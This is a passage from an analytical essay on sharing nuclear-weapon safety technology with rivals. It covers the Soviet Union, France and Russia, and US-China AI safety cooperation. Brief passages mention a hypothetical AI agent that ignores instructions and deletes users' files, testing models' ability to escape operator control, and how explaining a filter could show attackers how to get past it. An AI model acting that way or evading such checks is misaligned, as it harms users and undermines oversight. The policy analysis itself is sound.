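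Advocates of sharing can reply that a frightened government will disperse its weapons in a crisis whether or not it has locks. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan’s Nuclear Stockpile*, judged that after substantial American assistance Pakistan's arsenal was largely safe and secure "during peacetime". In peacetime, guards and fences protect a warhead in its bunker, but once a truck takes it away in a crisis, a lock may be the main protection left. The arithmetic can't settle how real recipients have behaved, which is a question for evidence.

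### What an explanation gives away

The United States keeps the workings of its PALs secret because explaining a lock also helps the listener think about how to defeat it. A useful explanation may also reveal something about the warhead around the lock. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes Sanger and Broad's report that some Bush administration officials feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weaponry, as the Clinton administration had feared with China.

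The recipient may also fail to keep the secret. In 2004 the world learned that A. Q. Khan, a leading Pakistani nuclear scientist, had been selling nuclear technology, and reportedly a bomb design, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Anything American officials told Pakistan about securing its weapons might have been sold too. People who wanted to help Pakistan concluded instead that its programme badly needed better security, but a lock on a warhead does not stop a scientist from selling drawings.

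Cryptographers design ciphers to resist an attacker who knows everything about them except the key. If the later PALs are as good as specialists in the 1980s believed, explaining one would do little to help anyone open an American weapon. Secrecy adds real protection only if the locks are weaker than that. A rival also needs an American weapon to practise on. Soviet troops, who might have overrun NATO bases in a war, were far more likely to capture one than Pakistani troops were, so it is a little odd that American officials were willing to describe the locks to Moscow in general terms.

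The risk to warhead secrets is harder to dismiss because it exists even if nothing is captured, though it depends on how much detail the giver supplies. Lewis recalls that a friend argued in 1999, after a coup in Pakistan, for declassifying basic information about PALs. A government can learn from such information that coded locks exist and roughly how they work without receiving any drawings.

### The price at home

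A president who shares safety technology gets no credit for the accidents it prevents, but opponents can immediately accuse him of giving away secrets. Frketic and colleagues regard domestic support as the first hurdle for any assistance. Their example is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991 to help the former Soviet republics dismantle and secure their weapons. Its budget shrank in 1995 even though supporters could tell voters that American money was destroying missiles once aimed at them. Frketic and colleagues expected more trouble winning support for help that made a foreign arsenal safer but left it intact.

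Critics of Nunn-Lugar also made the more substantial complaint that American aid freed Russia to spend its own money on other military projects. Allies may object too. Japan or South Korea, for instance, could see help for North Korea's arsenal as hostile.

The political damage from sharing explains why a leader may refuse to share even if sharing would make the country safer, but it doesn't show that sharing is a mistake. Leaders can sometimes overcome this obstacle, as they did with Nunn-Lugar. By 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped create the programme, credited it with separating 6,564 Russian warheads from their missiles.

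### The objections applied to AI

Some of these arguments apply poorly to AI. The Nonproliferation Treaty and the Atomic Energy Act concern nuclear technology, and no comparable treaty divides countries into those that may build advanced AI and those that may not. China already builds advanced AI, so in Feaver and Niou's terms it resembles the large power with a deployed arsenal. American help would hardly signal acceptance of something Washington could still prevent.

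The fear of strengthening the rival applies much better to alignment research. A lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive, but a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, as some alignment methods have done. RAND concludes that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and limit cooperation to subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting.

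Safety help could also lead a developer to release a system sooner. Imagine that a Chinese developer is holding back an AI agent because it sometimes ignores its instructions and deletes users' files. An American method that fixes most of these failures would let the company release the agent months earlier and to many more people. The remaining failures might then do more total damage than if the company had kept holding the agent back. As with a warhead in storage, the result depends on whether the developer would have waited without the help. A company under heavy competitive pressure might have released the faulty agent anyway.

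Even some safety tests and filters are sensitive. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know a good deal about how to make one. A full explanation of the filter that blocks such requests may also show an attacker how to phrase them to get past it.

Trust between the US and China is also low. On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

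A company can distill a rival's model without stealing any files, by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. Joint safety testing could make this easier if it gave Chinese researchers generous access to an American model. If the accusation is true, it suggests that some of the most likely recipients would use whatever they were given to improve their products. But it also weakens the case for withholding, because companies that can already extract abilities from American models through ordinary questions have less to gain from a safety exchange. How much more they could extract through an exchange would depend on the access it gave.

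Four days after the accusation, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down for the sake of safety. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the US and the world", and he wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these measures, though that doesn't make his fear wrong.

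If Amodei is right about the danger, even a small leak could do serious harm. In the earlier example, help was worth 0.5 units a year to the giver. If a Chinese lead would do 1,000 units of harm to the United States, and technical help raised the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm would be 1 unit, equal to two years of benefit. If help raised the chance by a full percentage point, the expected harm would be 10 units, or 20 years of benefit. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, just as nobody knows how likely an accident is to start a war.

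ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Amodei as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but Beijing paid more attention to the rest of his essay. Its foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", so an American official who proposed giving a Chinese laboratory a better way to control its models would have to explain why that was not helping China to win.

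## The case for sharing selectively

Agnew and his opponents argued about whether the United States should help its rivals. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks when such help is feasible. A government may decide that making a rival safer is worthwhile and still find that its engineers have no workable way to pass the technology on. Some writers on AI want the United States and China to exchange procedures and warnings while each keeps most or all of its techniques to itself.

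### Simple and complex devices

Ding's theory depends on how complex a safety technology is, meaning roughly how many parts it has and how closely they depend on each other and on the larger system around them. He compares two safety features of cars. A seat belt is nearly a separate piece of equipment, so a carmaker that has seen one can fit something similar to almost any car. Automatic braking has to work with the car's sensors, software and brakes, and engineers must tune it for each model, so a rival that has only heard about it still has most of the work to do.

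The earliest PALs were close to the seat-belt end. An official could simply suggest putting a coded switch in the arming circuit and letting someone else hold the code. A competent weapons laboratory could do the rest alone, without showing anyone its warheads. Later PALs were much more like automatic braking, since designers had to develop the lock and the warhead together. An environmental sensing device is also hard to copy because it has to match the flight of a particular missile. Sharing PALs can therefore mean very different things depending on the decade.

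Complex devices also require tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and that documents do not capture. An engineer who has built stronglinks for ten years knows which faults tend to appear in production and which odd test results are harmless, but she may never have written this down. To pass it on, she has to spend time with the other side's engineers and discuss their actual problems.

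That takes trust on both sides. The American engineer has to judge whether a question comes from someone trying to fix a lock or from someone fishing for warhead designs. The foreign engineer has to describe a weakness in his country's weapons to a person whose government might one day exploit it. Ding concludes that complex safety technology passes only between technical communities that already have good relations. If a government wants to share, his theory makes these predictions:

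| | Engineers have weak ties | Engineers have strong ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple device** | Sharing succeeds (Soviet Union, 1960s) | Sharing succeeds easily |
| **Complex device** | Sharing fails (China, 1990s; Pakistan, after 2001) | Sharing succeeds (Russia, 1990s) |

The top right cell is a weak test, since almost any theory would predict success there. The bottom row matters most, because Ding expects a willing government to succeed with Russia and fail with China and Pakistan, even with the same device.

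Under this theory, the giver faces a dilemma. An engineer who visits a foreign laboratory often enough to learn how to fit a better lock may also learn much about the warheads there. Restricting the exchange to approved documents protects the secrets but removes the tacit knowledge that made the exchange worthwhile. The dilemma is worst for the most advanced devices, which offer the best protection and are the most closely tied to the weapon's design.

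### Willingness or feasibility

The American government's willingness to share explains the three cases about as well as tacit knowledge does. Washington badly wanted to secure Russia's warheads in the 1990s, because the Soviet collapse had left thousands of them in the hands of a state short of money. It was much less keen to help China or Pakistan, because officials feared improving China's warheads and the State Department considered help to Pakistan illegal.

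Karson Elmgren supports Ding on this point in a commentary for RAND, writing that circumstances tended to favour sharing with China and Pakistan but that the lack of earlier contact got in the way. To separate the two explanations, one would want a case in which a government clearly wanted to share a complex device but failed for lack of ties, or one in which it had good ties but did not want to share.

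Recent American cooperation with China comes close to the latter. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford University ran a programme with Chinese nuclear experts on problems such as protecting against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, write that the programme built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries, as Ding would expect. The two governments also jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Although the experts still knew each other, strategic competition has since derailed the governments' official work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation (NTI (2026)).

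This shows that good ties can't keep official cooperation going by themselves. It doesn't refute Ding, who argues that willingness is not enough but doesn't claim that good ties are. The cooperation was also mostly about protecting nuclear material and facilities, which is easier to discuss than the inside of a warhead.

Politics may also create the ties in the first place. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who took part in much of this cooperation, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that scientific work with China followed the political opening of the early 1970s, and that nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety came shortly afterwards. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as an example of cooperation between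 rivals. In that experiment, American and Soviet scientists were able to measure explosions at each other's nuclear test sites only because their leaders had agreed to it.

If ties between engineers come from politics, Ding's two conditions are less separate than they look, but they still change at different speeds. A president can decide to help a rival within days of a frightening accident, but engineers take years to get to know each other. A government that waits to build these ties until it wants to share something complex may be too late, so it has a reason to start technical contacts early, even if political will explains most of the historical cases.

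Talks outside government, which diplomats call Track II, can preserve some of these contacts when official relations are poor. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries to the centre outside Beijing for a dialogue that has taken place several times since 2018.

### Procedures without techniques

Elmgren wants AI experts to start such contacts now, but he doubts that they should exchange techniques, mainly because much AI safety technology can also make AI systems more capable. He describes three ways this can happen.

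Some alignment methods can serve either safety or political control without modification. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers with higher ratings. The method works whatever the raters value, so a developer can use it to make a model honest or to make it follow Communist Party ideology.

Developers can also repurpose a safety test. Suppose American evaluators build simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. A developer that obtains the networks could train a model on them, rewarding it each time it breaks in.

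Safety research can also help developers build better models in ways nobody foresaw. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its output. Researchers pursue it largely to check whether a model is safe. But Elmgren notes that a few of its discoveries have inspired changes to the basic design of models that made them more efficient. Greater efficiency doesn't make a model safer, and it particularly helps developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese developers are because of American export controls.

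Elmgren therefore suggests that governments and their experts discuss how to manage risk:

- They could compare risk management frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and another from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They could also discuss "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, then it will put certain safeguards in place.
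- They could define red lines, meaning thresholds at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause greater concern.
- They could exchange experience of incident reporting, in which developers tell an authority when something has gone wrong.
- They could share lessons about setting up and running a government institute for AI safety.

For a laboratory, this would mean deciding in advance which results should make it stop and whom it should tell. It would not have to show a rival how it trains its models.

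The United States might also learn from these exchanges. When Elmgren wrote in January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a scheme might work. China had no official national counterpart to the US AI Safety Institute, but Elmgren thought exchanges could go ahead without one, since several Chinese institutions were doing similar work and senior people at some of them had spoken publicly about the risks.

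Other supporters of cooperation would share more. In ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro argues that the two countries can work together on technical safety without having similar laws. He would add joint research and red-team testing to incident reporting. Elmgren expects the leaks to come from joint research, because researchers who solve a problem together can't easily decide afterwards which parts of the solution each side may keep.

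### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements between the two countries are probably impossible for now, and that each government should instead make its own AI systems safer, whatever the other does, because its own security requires it. The most important decisions would be domestic, and talks between the countries would help each government make them well.

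One purpose of the talks would be to make both countries better at building AI safely, mainly by exchanging warnings about new threats and sharing methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design new pathogens or escape a human operator's control. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and Track II meetings could cover the rest. Sheehan also wants American officials to study how China regulates AI. China requires developers to register and test their models, and experts from industry, academia and government write the technical standards. He thinks the United States could learn from these procedures, though he rejects the parts of the system that restrict speech.

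The other purpose is to let each side find out what the other is doing about safety. If American officials know nothing about Chinese testing, they will probably assume there isn't any and feel pressure to cut corners themselves. Chinese officials may assume the same about American companies. Sheehan doesn't expect either side to believe the other's promises. But an official who has sat through several days of detailed questions can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, which helps to predict, though not with certainty, what it will do.

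Sheehan opposes loosening American controls on chips in return for more safety work by China, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

He is more willing than Elmgren to share techniques. He writes that if a method would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, it is probably one "that we would want even our adversaries to adopt". If a technical exchange seems too risky, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing instead.

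The percentages for safety and capability cannot be compared directly, because they are not in the same units. In the earlier example, the giver expected to lose 1 unit a year from a rival's accidents, so making the rival 25 per cent safer would reduce that loss by 0.25 units a year. If the 2 per cent gain in capability raised the chance of a Chinese lead by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss on the earlier figures would be 1 unit, which the safety gain would take four years to offset. Someone less worried about a Chinese lead would find sharing much more favourable with the same percentages. Nobody can yet measure either percentage with much confidence, so the decision would rest on experts' judgment.

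### How much procedures can change

Sharing only procedures may not make anyone's AI systems much safer. If an AI agent deletes users' files and its developer reports the incident, other developers learn that this can happen, but not how to train an agent that won't do it. Similarly, two governments can agree on a red line that no company should release a model able to help a novice build a biological weapon, but the agreement is worth little if one country's companies have no good test for that ability. Such a test is a technique, and Elmgren is wary of sharing techniques.

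Some procedures work without special technology. One country can explain the two-person rule to another in a few minutes. An AI company could likewise require two employees to approve any change to the system that monitors its agents. But such rules guard mainly against human mistakes and misconduct, and much less against a model that behaves badly for reasons its developers don't understand.

Warnings can reduce the harm from an accident that has already happened. If the giver's whole loss in the earlier example comes from the risk of war, halving the chance that an accident leads to war would reduce that loss by 0.5 units a year, as much as halving the number of accidents would. Nobody would have to reveal a technique. The United States and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed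 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and it could help in this way.

But a government that had attacked on purpose would also have a reason to call the attack an accident, so a warning is much more useful if it includes details the other side can check. A warning would also do less to limit the harm from an AI-designed pathogen, because that harm would come mainly from the disease rather than from a misunderstanding.

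Sharing procedures still carries some risk of making a rival bolder. RAND concedes that better risk management could encourage China to use AI in more dangerous settings, much as seat belts and brakes might encourage a driver to go faster. If each use of a system became 25 per cent less likely to cause an accident, a one-third increase in use would return the number of accidents to its original level (0.75 × 4/3 = 1).

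Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. Ding's theory may offer the best defence of starting with procedures. Experts who meet to discuss incident reports get to know each other, and they may be able to exchange something more complex later if their governments want them to. Elmgren makes this argument too, and hopes the meetings will build some trust. Sheehan considers trust between the two governments unrealistic and unnecessary. Both may be right, since engineers can trust each other even when their governments don't. The engineers will still need their governments' permission to share anything sensitive.

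### Five disputed questions

Much of the disagreement over sharing, withholding and sharing selectively comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Can engineers pass on safety know-how without giving away weapon secrets? Ding thinks that they can if the device is simple or if they already trust each other, while many American officials feared that explaining a lock would reveal too much about the warhead.
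2. Will a rival accept the help? Agnew assumed that any nuclear power would want a lock, but a government may suspect a device or a piece of advice that comes from an adversary.
3. Does the help make the recipient safer, or does it encourage the recipient to take more risks? Feaver's argument about locks and readiness and Elmgren's comparison with seat belts both raise this possibility.
4. Is there an alignment method that one developer could hand to another as the United States could hand over the idea of a coded lock? The answer depends on how much tacit knowledge the method requires and how much more capable it would make the recipient's models.
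5. How much have AI rivals shared already, and did they share techniques or only general advice? Castro's proposal for joint research would be a much larger step if they have so far exchanged little beyond principles.

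## Can safety know-how be passed on without weapon secrets? The Soviet Union, France and Russia

The United States passed safety know-how to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, to France from the early 1970s and to Russia in the 1990s. All of them already had nuclear weapons, so the help could not give anyone the bomb. The risk was that explaining a safety device well enough to be useful might also reveal details of the warhead around it, a concern officials later had about helping Pakistan.

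### The Soviet Union, 1961–1963

American officials began to disclose the idea of the locks in 1961, when they approved a magazine article about it. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave them a stronger reason to talk, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both put forces on high alert and one Soviet crew that fired without orders could have started a war. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American precautions in a public speech. He was recommending a programme that had barely begun, since Kennedy had ordered the locks only six months earlier. In 1963 Americans raised the subject with Soviet scientists at a meeting in Chicago and at one of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control unofficially.

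The Americans had very little to explain. Thomas Schelling, an economist who advised the government on nuclear strategy, remarked on how simple the idea of a coded switch was, and they could pass it on without describing a circuit or the inside of a warhead. Speaking publicly also helped, because McNaughton said only what he was willing to tell everyone and so didn't have to judge whether a particular Soviet listener was trying to learn secrets.

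Some officials objected anyway because they thought reliable locks would make Soviet leaders more willing to put their weapons on alert, not because they feared for American secrets. Feaver would raise the same objection in 1991.

The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its own weapons, and Ding counts this as a successful transfer. But the evidence that Moscow adopted locks because Americans had described them is thin, and consists mostly of the fact that the locks came after the disclosures. The Communist Party had its own reasons to want a firm grip on its officers, and a Soviet engineer could easily have thought of such a simple idea without help. A Soviet order for locks that cited McNaughton's speech would prove the connection. Without evidence of that kind, one can say only that the disclosures did the United States almost no harm and may have done some good.

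### France and its questions

France wanted far more than an idea. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations had opposed its nuclear force, partly because they feared it would drag the United States into a nuclear war. *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, written for WMD Junction by the French nuclear strategy specialist Bruno Tertrais, dates the turning point to 1970. President Nixon had accepted that he could not stop the French force and decided to help improve it. A better French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union, and helping would let Washington learn more about it.

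In March 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote to the president about possible aid to France in three areas, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive lists as advanced computers, ballistic missiles and nuclear safety. In November Secretary of State Rogers (1971), in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, relayed a letter from John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, to Jean Blancard, who ran French arms procurement. Foster set out which safety procedures and systems the two countries could discuss. He ruled out all Restricted Data, which includes warhead design, and Formerly Restricted Data, which mainly concerns how the armed forces store and use their weapons.

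In the missile talks, French specialists sent technical questions, and the Americans answered as far as their instructions allowed. Papers forwarded with *Memorandum from Helmut Sonnenfeldt to Henry A. Kissinger, 'Nuclear Cooperation with France'* (Sonnenfeldt, 1973) show how hard it was to limit these exchanges. In May 1973 Blancard asked to extend the arrangement to some new subjects. The senior American at the meeting agreed but was uneasy, because the French seemed to be exploring every possible improvement to their next generation of missiles. He worried that France might think the Americans unhelpful if they held back, but that answering freely might give away things that would be hard to explain to Congress.

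A few months later Robert Galley, the French defence minister, submitted a list of requests that covered nearly every part of a modern nuclear force. He asked about missiles that carry several warheads, underground testing, a powerful American computer and better explosives. He also asked about the "trigger" of a thermonuclear warhead, the fission bomb that sets off the fusion stage. The French wanted a smaller and lighter trigger, partly to achieve what they called "autosafety", which seems to mean that the trigger's design makes it safe. Nobody could advise the French on making the trigger safe in this way without also advising them on how to build it.

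William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, warned that agreeing to such subjects would cross a line "drawn in all previous cooperation", and that the programme could go further than American cooperation with Britain. The administration went ahead, and by September it had a six-part plan that included giving France "negative guidance" on the trigger. Foster was to handle this guidance personally, starting in mid-October.

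### How negative guidance worked

In negative guidance, French engineers described what they were trying or considering, and an American who knew how such weapons worked told them whether they were on the right track. He gave them no drawings and did not describe an American warhead. History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear* (2011) compares the method to twenty questions.

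The method was a way around the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the transfer of warhead design information. On a narrow reading of the law, an American who told a French colleague that he was wasting his time had not transferred a design. Tertrais writes that Washington used the method to avoid breaking the law, but he thinks it may sometimes have violated the law's spirit, if not its letter.

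The distinction is weak when judged by what the listener learns. Suppose a laboratory has eight possible designs for a component, only one of which will work, and needs a year to test each. Testing them one at a time, the laboratory will take four and a half years on average to reach the right one. If an American who knows the answer will respond to yes-or-no questions, the laboratory can ask whether the right design is among the first four, then halve the remaining group twice more. Those three answers identify the design in an afternoon. Twenty answers could in principle pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576).

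Real conversations are less efficient than this, because engineers don't begin with a complete list of designs and an adviser can decline to answer. Negative guidance also can't help with an approach the questioners have never thought of. Still, the rule limited the form of the answers much more than their content, so it did more to protect American officials from the charge of handing over a design than to protect the knowledge that had gone into American designs.

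The administration also barred the Americans from passing on anything classified above Confidential, the lowest level of secrecy, apart from some intelligence on Soviet missile defences. It planned to post an Air Force colonel to the Paris embassy to attend and report on every meeting. One officer would keep a single file of everything approved and exchanged. For penetration aids, which help warheads get past missile defences, the American team could say which French ideas it preferred but needed approval before passing on any American technology.

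The safety talks had a different rule. The Americans could discuss safety techniques and even specific devices with a French official, as long as the French could not infer from the discussion how American warheads were designed. This rule was more sensible because the risk lies in what the listener can work out. But it is much harder to follow than a rule against showing drawings, since the speaker has to guess what the listener already knows.

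Nobody could be sure that the engineers kept to these limits. Richard Ullman, the Princeton political scientist who revealed the programme in *Foreign Policy* magazine in 1989, had interviewed more than 100 former officials. They admitted they were not confident that anyone knew what American scientists told French colleagues "over lunch and dinner". The historian William Burr repeated the remark in a 2011 study, which the blog post *US Secretly Aided French Nuclear Program* (2020) excerpts. Engineers pass on tacit knowledge most easily in this kind of conversation, so the meals may have been both the most useful and the least controlled part of the exchange.

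### What France received

French requests kept growing. *Memorandum from John B. Walsh to the Secretary of Defense* (Walsh, December 1974) describes the missile aid and the safety talks, and how both might expand. Early the next year, Kissinger told President Ford in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that the latest French list of requests went far beyond the existing help. The list included warhead design and the testing of French devices in Nevada.

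Ullman wrote in his article that the arrangement had "almost certainly" broken American law, because a 1958 amendment had in effect limited nuclear cooperation of this kind to Britain. The administration of George H. W. Bush confirmed the cooperation but denied that it was illegal or even covert. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the administration cited a 1961 agreement with France that covered matters such as training, military planning and the operation of delivery systems. The two countries had suspended that agreement in 1966, when President de Gaulle pulled French forces out of NATO's command, and resumed it in 1972. A 1985 amendment extended it to cover classified information about the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities and installations. Tertrais thinks this amendment finally made the cooperation comply with American law,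 which suggests that it had not fully complied before.

Ullman himself wrote that most of the exchanges had "steered away from the actual design of nuclear weapons". Tertrais also knows of no case in which Washington gave France a warhead design or anything else it could not have developed alone. Both judgments rest on disclosures by officials who didn't know about the lunches. Even less is public about what the safety talks achieved. The records show that the two sides discussed techniques and devices, but not which French weapons became safer as a result.

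### A filter and an armoured blanket

American work with Soviet weapon laboratories began in 1988 with two nuclear tests, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site to see whether it could check compliance with a treaty limiting the size of tests. The Americans preferred to use a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was.

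Soviet scientists worried that the cable might pick up interference from the explosion's electromagnetic pulse and reveal something secret about the bomb. They could hardly explain this worry without hinting at the secret. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of scientists and officials from both countries. In it, Evgeny Avrorin, of the weapon institute at Snezhinsk in the Urals, recalled that the solution was to filter out the pulse's high frequencies, which the measurement didn't need. He thought the experiment shaped all the later cooperation because it taught the two sides to work together at the edge of what was secret.

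The filter worked because the useful signal and the secret one were at different frequencies. Early help under the Nunn-Lugar programme had a similar advantage, because most of it concerned things outside the warhead. In 1992 Russia had to bring warheads home by rail from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The first American offer it accepted was armoured blankets to cover them on the trains, a former manager of the American programme recalls in an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. In May that year engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for most of a warhead's non-nuclear parts, had shown a Russian delegation a Kevlar blanket that had stopped a bullet. A photograph of the occasion appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*. An engineer can make such a blanket knowing roughly how large the warhead is, without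 knowing how it works.

The United States also agreed to develop accident-resistant containers for pits, the plutonium cores of warheads that Russia was taking apart. This was harder because the designers had to know the pits' size and heat output, which can reveal something about a warhead's design. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project at Sandia, remembered these as delicate subjects. Rady Ilkaev, the main Russian contact, dealt with them by working out which facts the project required and dismissing the rest. A physicist who knew the weapons could do this quickly, but an official without that knowledge would probably have had to refuse every question or refer it to a superior.

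According to Ilkaev, Russia was interested because, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, most of its weapon specialists had come to think that rules and training were not enough and that they needed technical measures to limit the effects of human error. They believed the Americans were ahead in such measures.

### Counting warheads

By the mid-1990s, American help had shifted from trains to storage sites belonging to the 12th Main Directorate of Russia's Ministry of Defence. The directorate accepted 50 kilometres of triple-layered fencing with sensors but would not let Americans see the sites, so it shipped and installed the fencing itself.

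Counting warheads was slow. Each warhead travelled with a paper "passport" that recorded everything done to it, and storage sites faxed their figures to headquarters. The directorate estimated that a complete audit would take two to three weeks. In 1995 an American team brought to Moscow an electronic system that ran on Oracle software. The team had loaded it with dummy data based on unclassified historical information about Russian sites, and demonstrated how it would track a shipment or run an audit.

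The Russians liked it but worried that the software might contain a hidden way for the West to track their warheads. After weeks of negotiation, Oracle let Russian experts examine all of its code in a clean room at its California headquarters, but they could not take in any electronic device, or even pen and paper. The Russian military also X-rayed the hardware. The United States paid for shielding in the walls of the server rooms to stop anyone outside, presumably including American spies, from picking up the computers' emissions. When builders finished the command centre in Moscow, the Americans confirmed that it was complete and never went in again.

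Russia, the recipient, had far more secrets at risk here than the United States, because the work could reveal where its warheads were and when they moved. American opponents of sharing have mainly worried about what the giver reveals. The engineers protected Russia's secrets by discussing how the database should work, including what it should record and who should be able to change an entry. They did this for years without exchanging serial numbers, passcodes or dismantlement schedules.

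The finished system cost the United States about $115 million, and the directorate said it could audit the whole inventory within a couple of hours. That would be a large improvement, but the Americans could not visit to check the estimate. When the system expanded to bases of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based long-range missiles, the Pentagon worried that it might be helping Russia manage warheads that were ready for use. It accepted the Russian ministry's assurance that the system would cover only warheads in storage.

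### The warhead exchange

Nunn-Lugar supplied equipment, but it gave weapon scientists no clear authority to discuss the safety of the warheads themselves. At the end of 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos, Russian visitors asked for talks about taking warheads apart. Paul White, their contact at the laboratory, reported the request to Washington. While he waited for an answer, Sandia put up $1 million from its weapons budget and, with the State Department's approval, began holding seminars with the Russian institutes in 1993. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, together worth $500,000.

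White thought the seminars helped the two governments believe that their scientists could handle such subjects. When formal negotiations opened in February 1994, they took only three rounds. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994), signed in Moscow on 16 December, created the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. It covered three subjects:

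- safety and security while warheads are being dismantled;
- protection of warheads and their parts "through external means", such as containers, vehicles and guards' equipment;
- what the public could already learn about warhead design from open sources, and what either country should allow anyone to publish.

Article 6 begins, "Only unclassified technical information shall be exchanged". It also allows either side to mark unclassified information as sensitive, in which case the other side must limit how many people see it and may not pass it to outsiders without permission. Olga Vorontsova, who worked on the exchange at the Russian institute in Sarov, told Hecker that this produced three kinds of information: some that the two sides could never exchange, some that only American and Russian specialists could share, and some that anyone could have.

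The most useful innovation was restricting some shared material to the specialists. A detailed account of how a storage site might fail could help both countries, but it would also interest a terrorist, so McNaughton could not have put it in a speech. Secrecy laws usually protect a country's information from other governments, but here two governments were protecting shared information from everyone else.

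Some of the exchanges were very practical. When workers dismantle an old warhead, the chemical explosive sometimes sticks to other components, and prying it off is dangerous. In 2000 specialists from the Livermore laboratory described how they dissolved it with dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russians replied that the United States "has given us a gift". Livermore had told them how to clean a component without telling them how to design it. John Ruminer, who led the American delegation to a workshop in Sarov that year, came away confident that Russian dismantlement procedures were as rigorous as American ones, which would have been useful for his own government to know even if the Russians had learned nothing.

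### TOBOS

The project that went furthest was to monitor warheads in their containers. An inventory records where a warhead should be, but a monitor on the container can show what is happening to it in storage or on the road. Russia had accepted American fences and, after long inspection, American software, but it would not put American monitors on its warheads. A monitor stays beside a warhead for years and sends reports about it, so a hidden component could reveal to a foreign government where the warhead was and perhaps something about what was inside. Inspecting one sample would not rule out hidden components in the other monitors.

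Russian institutes and companies therefore developed their own equipment under the exchange, the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS), with Sandia as their partner. Sandia was developing its own system, the T-1, at the same time. VNIIA, the Moscow institute most like Sandia, then tested a T-1 that Sandia had supplied, and Sandia tested an AMIS. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said the tests proved that both systems worked and did much the same things.

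By swapping finished equipment, the teams could learn a good deal from each other. An engineer with a working system can study how it behaves and look for faults that its designers have stopped noticing. The teams did not need to discuss what was in the container, because a monitor has to detect events such as heating, movement or opening, and testers can produce these with an empty container or a dummy load. This made it fairly easy to obey the exchange's rule against classified information, which kept warhead design out of the discussion.

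Sandia's engineers learned how a Russian monitor worked, which might help someone defeat it. Russian officials evidently accepted this risk, perhaps because they most feared theft by insiders, who would not need Sandia to tell them about the equipment. Vorontsova named the threat of an "insider" terrorist, unthinkable in Soviet times, as one motive for the exchange.

AMIS was a prototype, and the Russian military had to decide whether to adopt such a system. The TOBOS project, named from the Russian for "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems", introduced the technique to the 12th Main Directorate. The directorate offered the use of a Ministry of Defence research centre in the north of Saint Petersburg, where specialists from its institutes tested versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also took part. Sviridov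 believed TOBOS was the only project in the exchange that actively involved both countries' weapon laboratories and both militaries.

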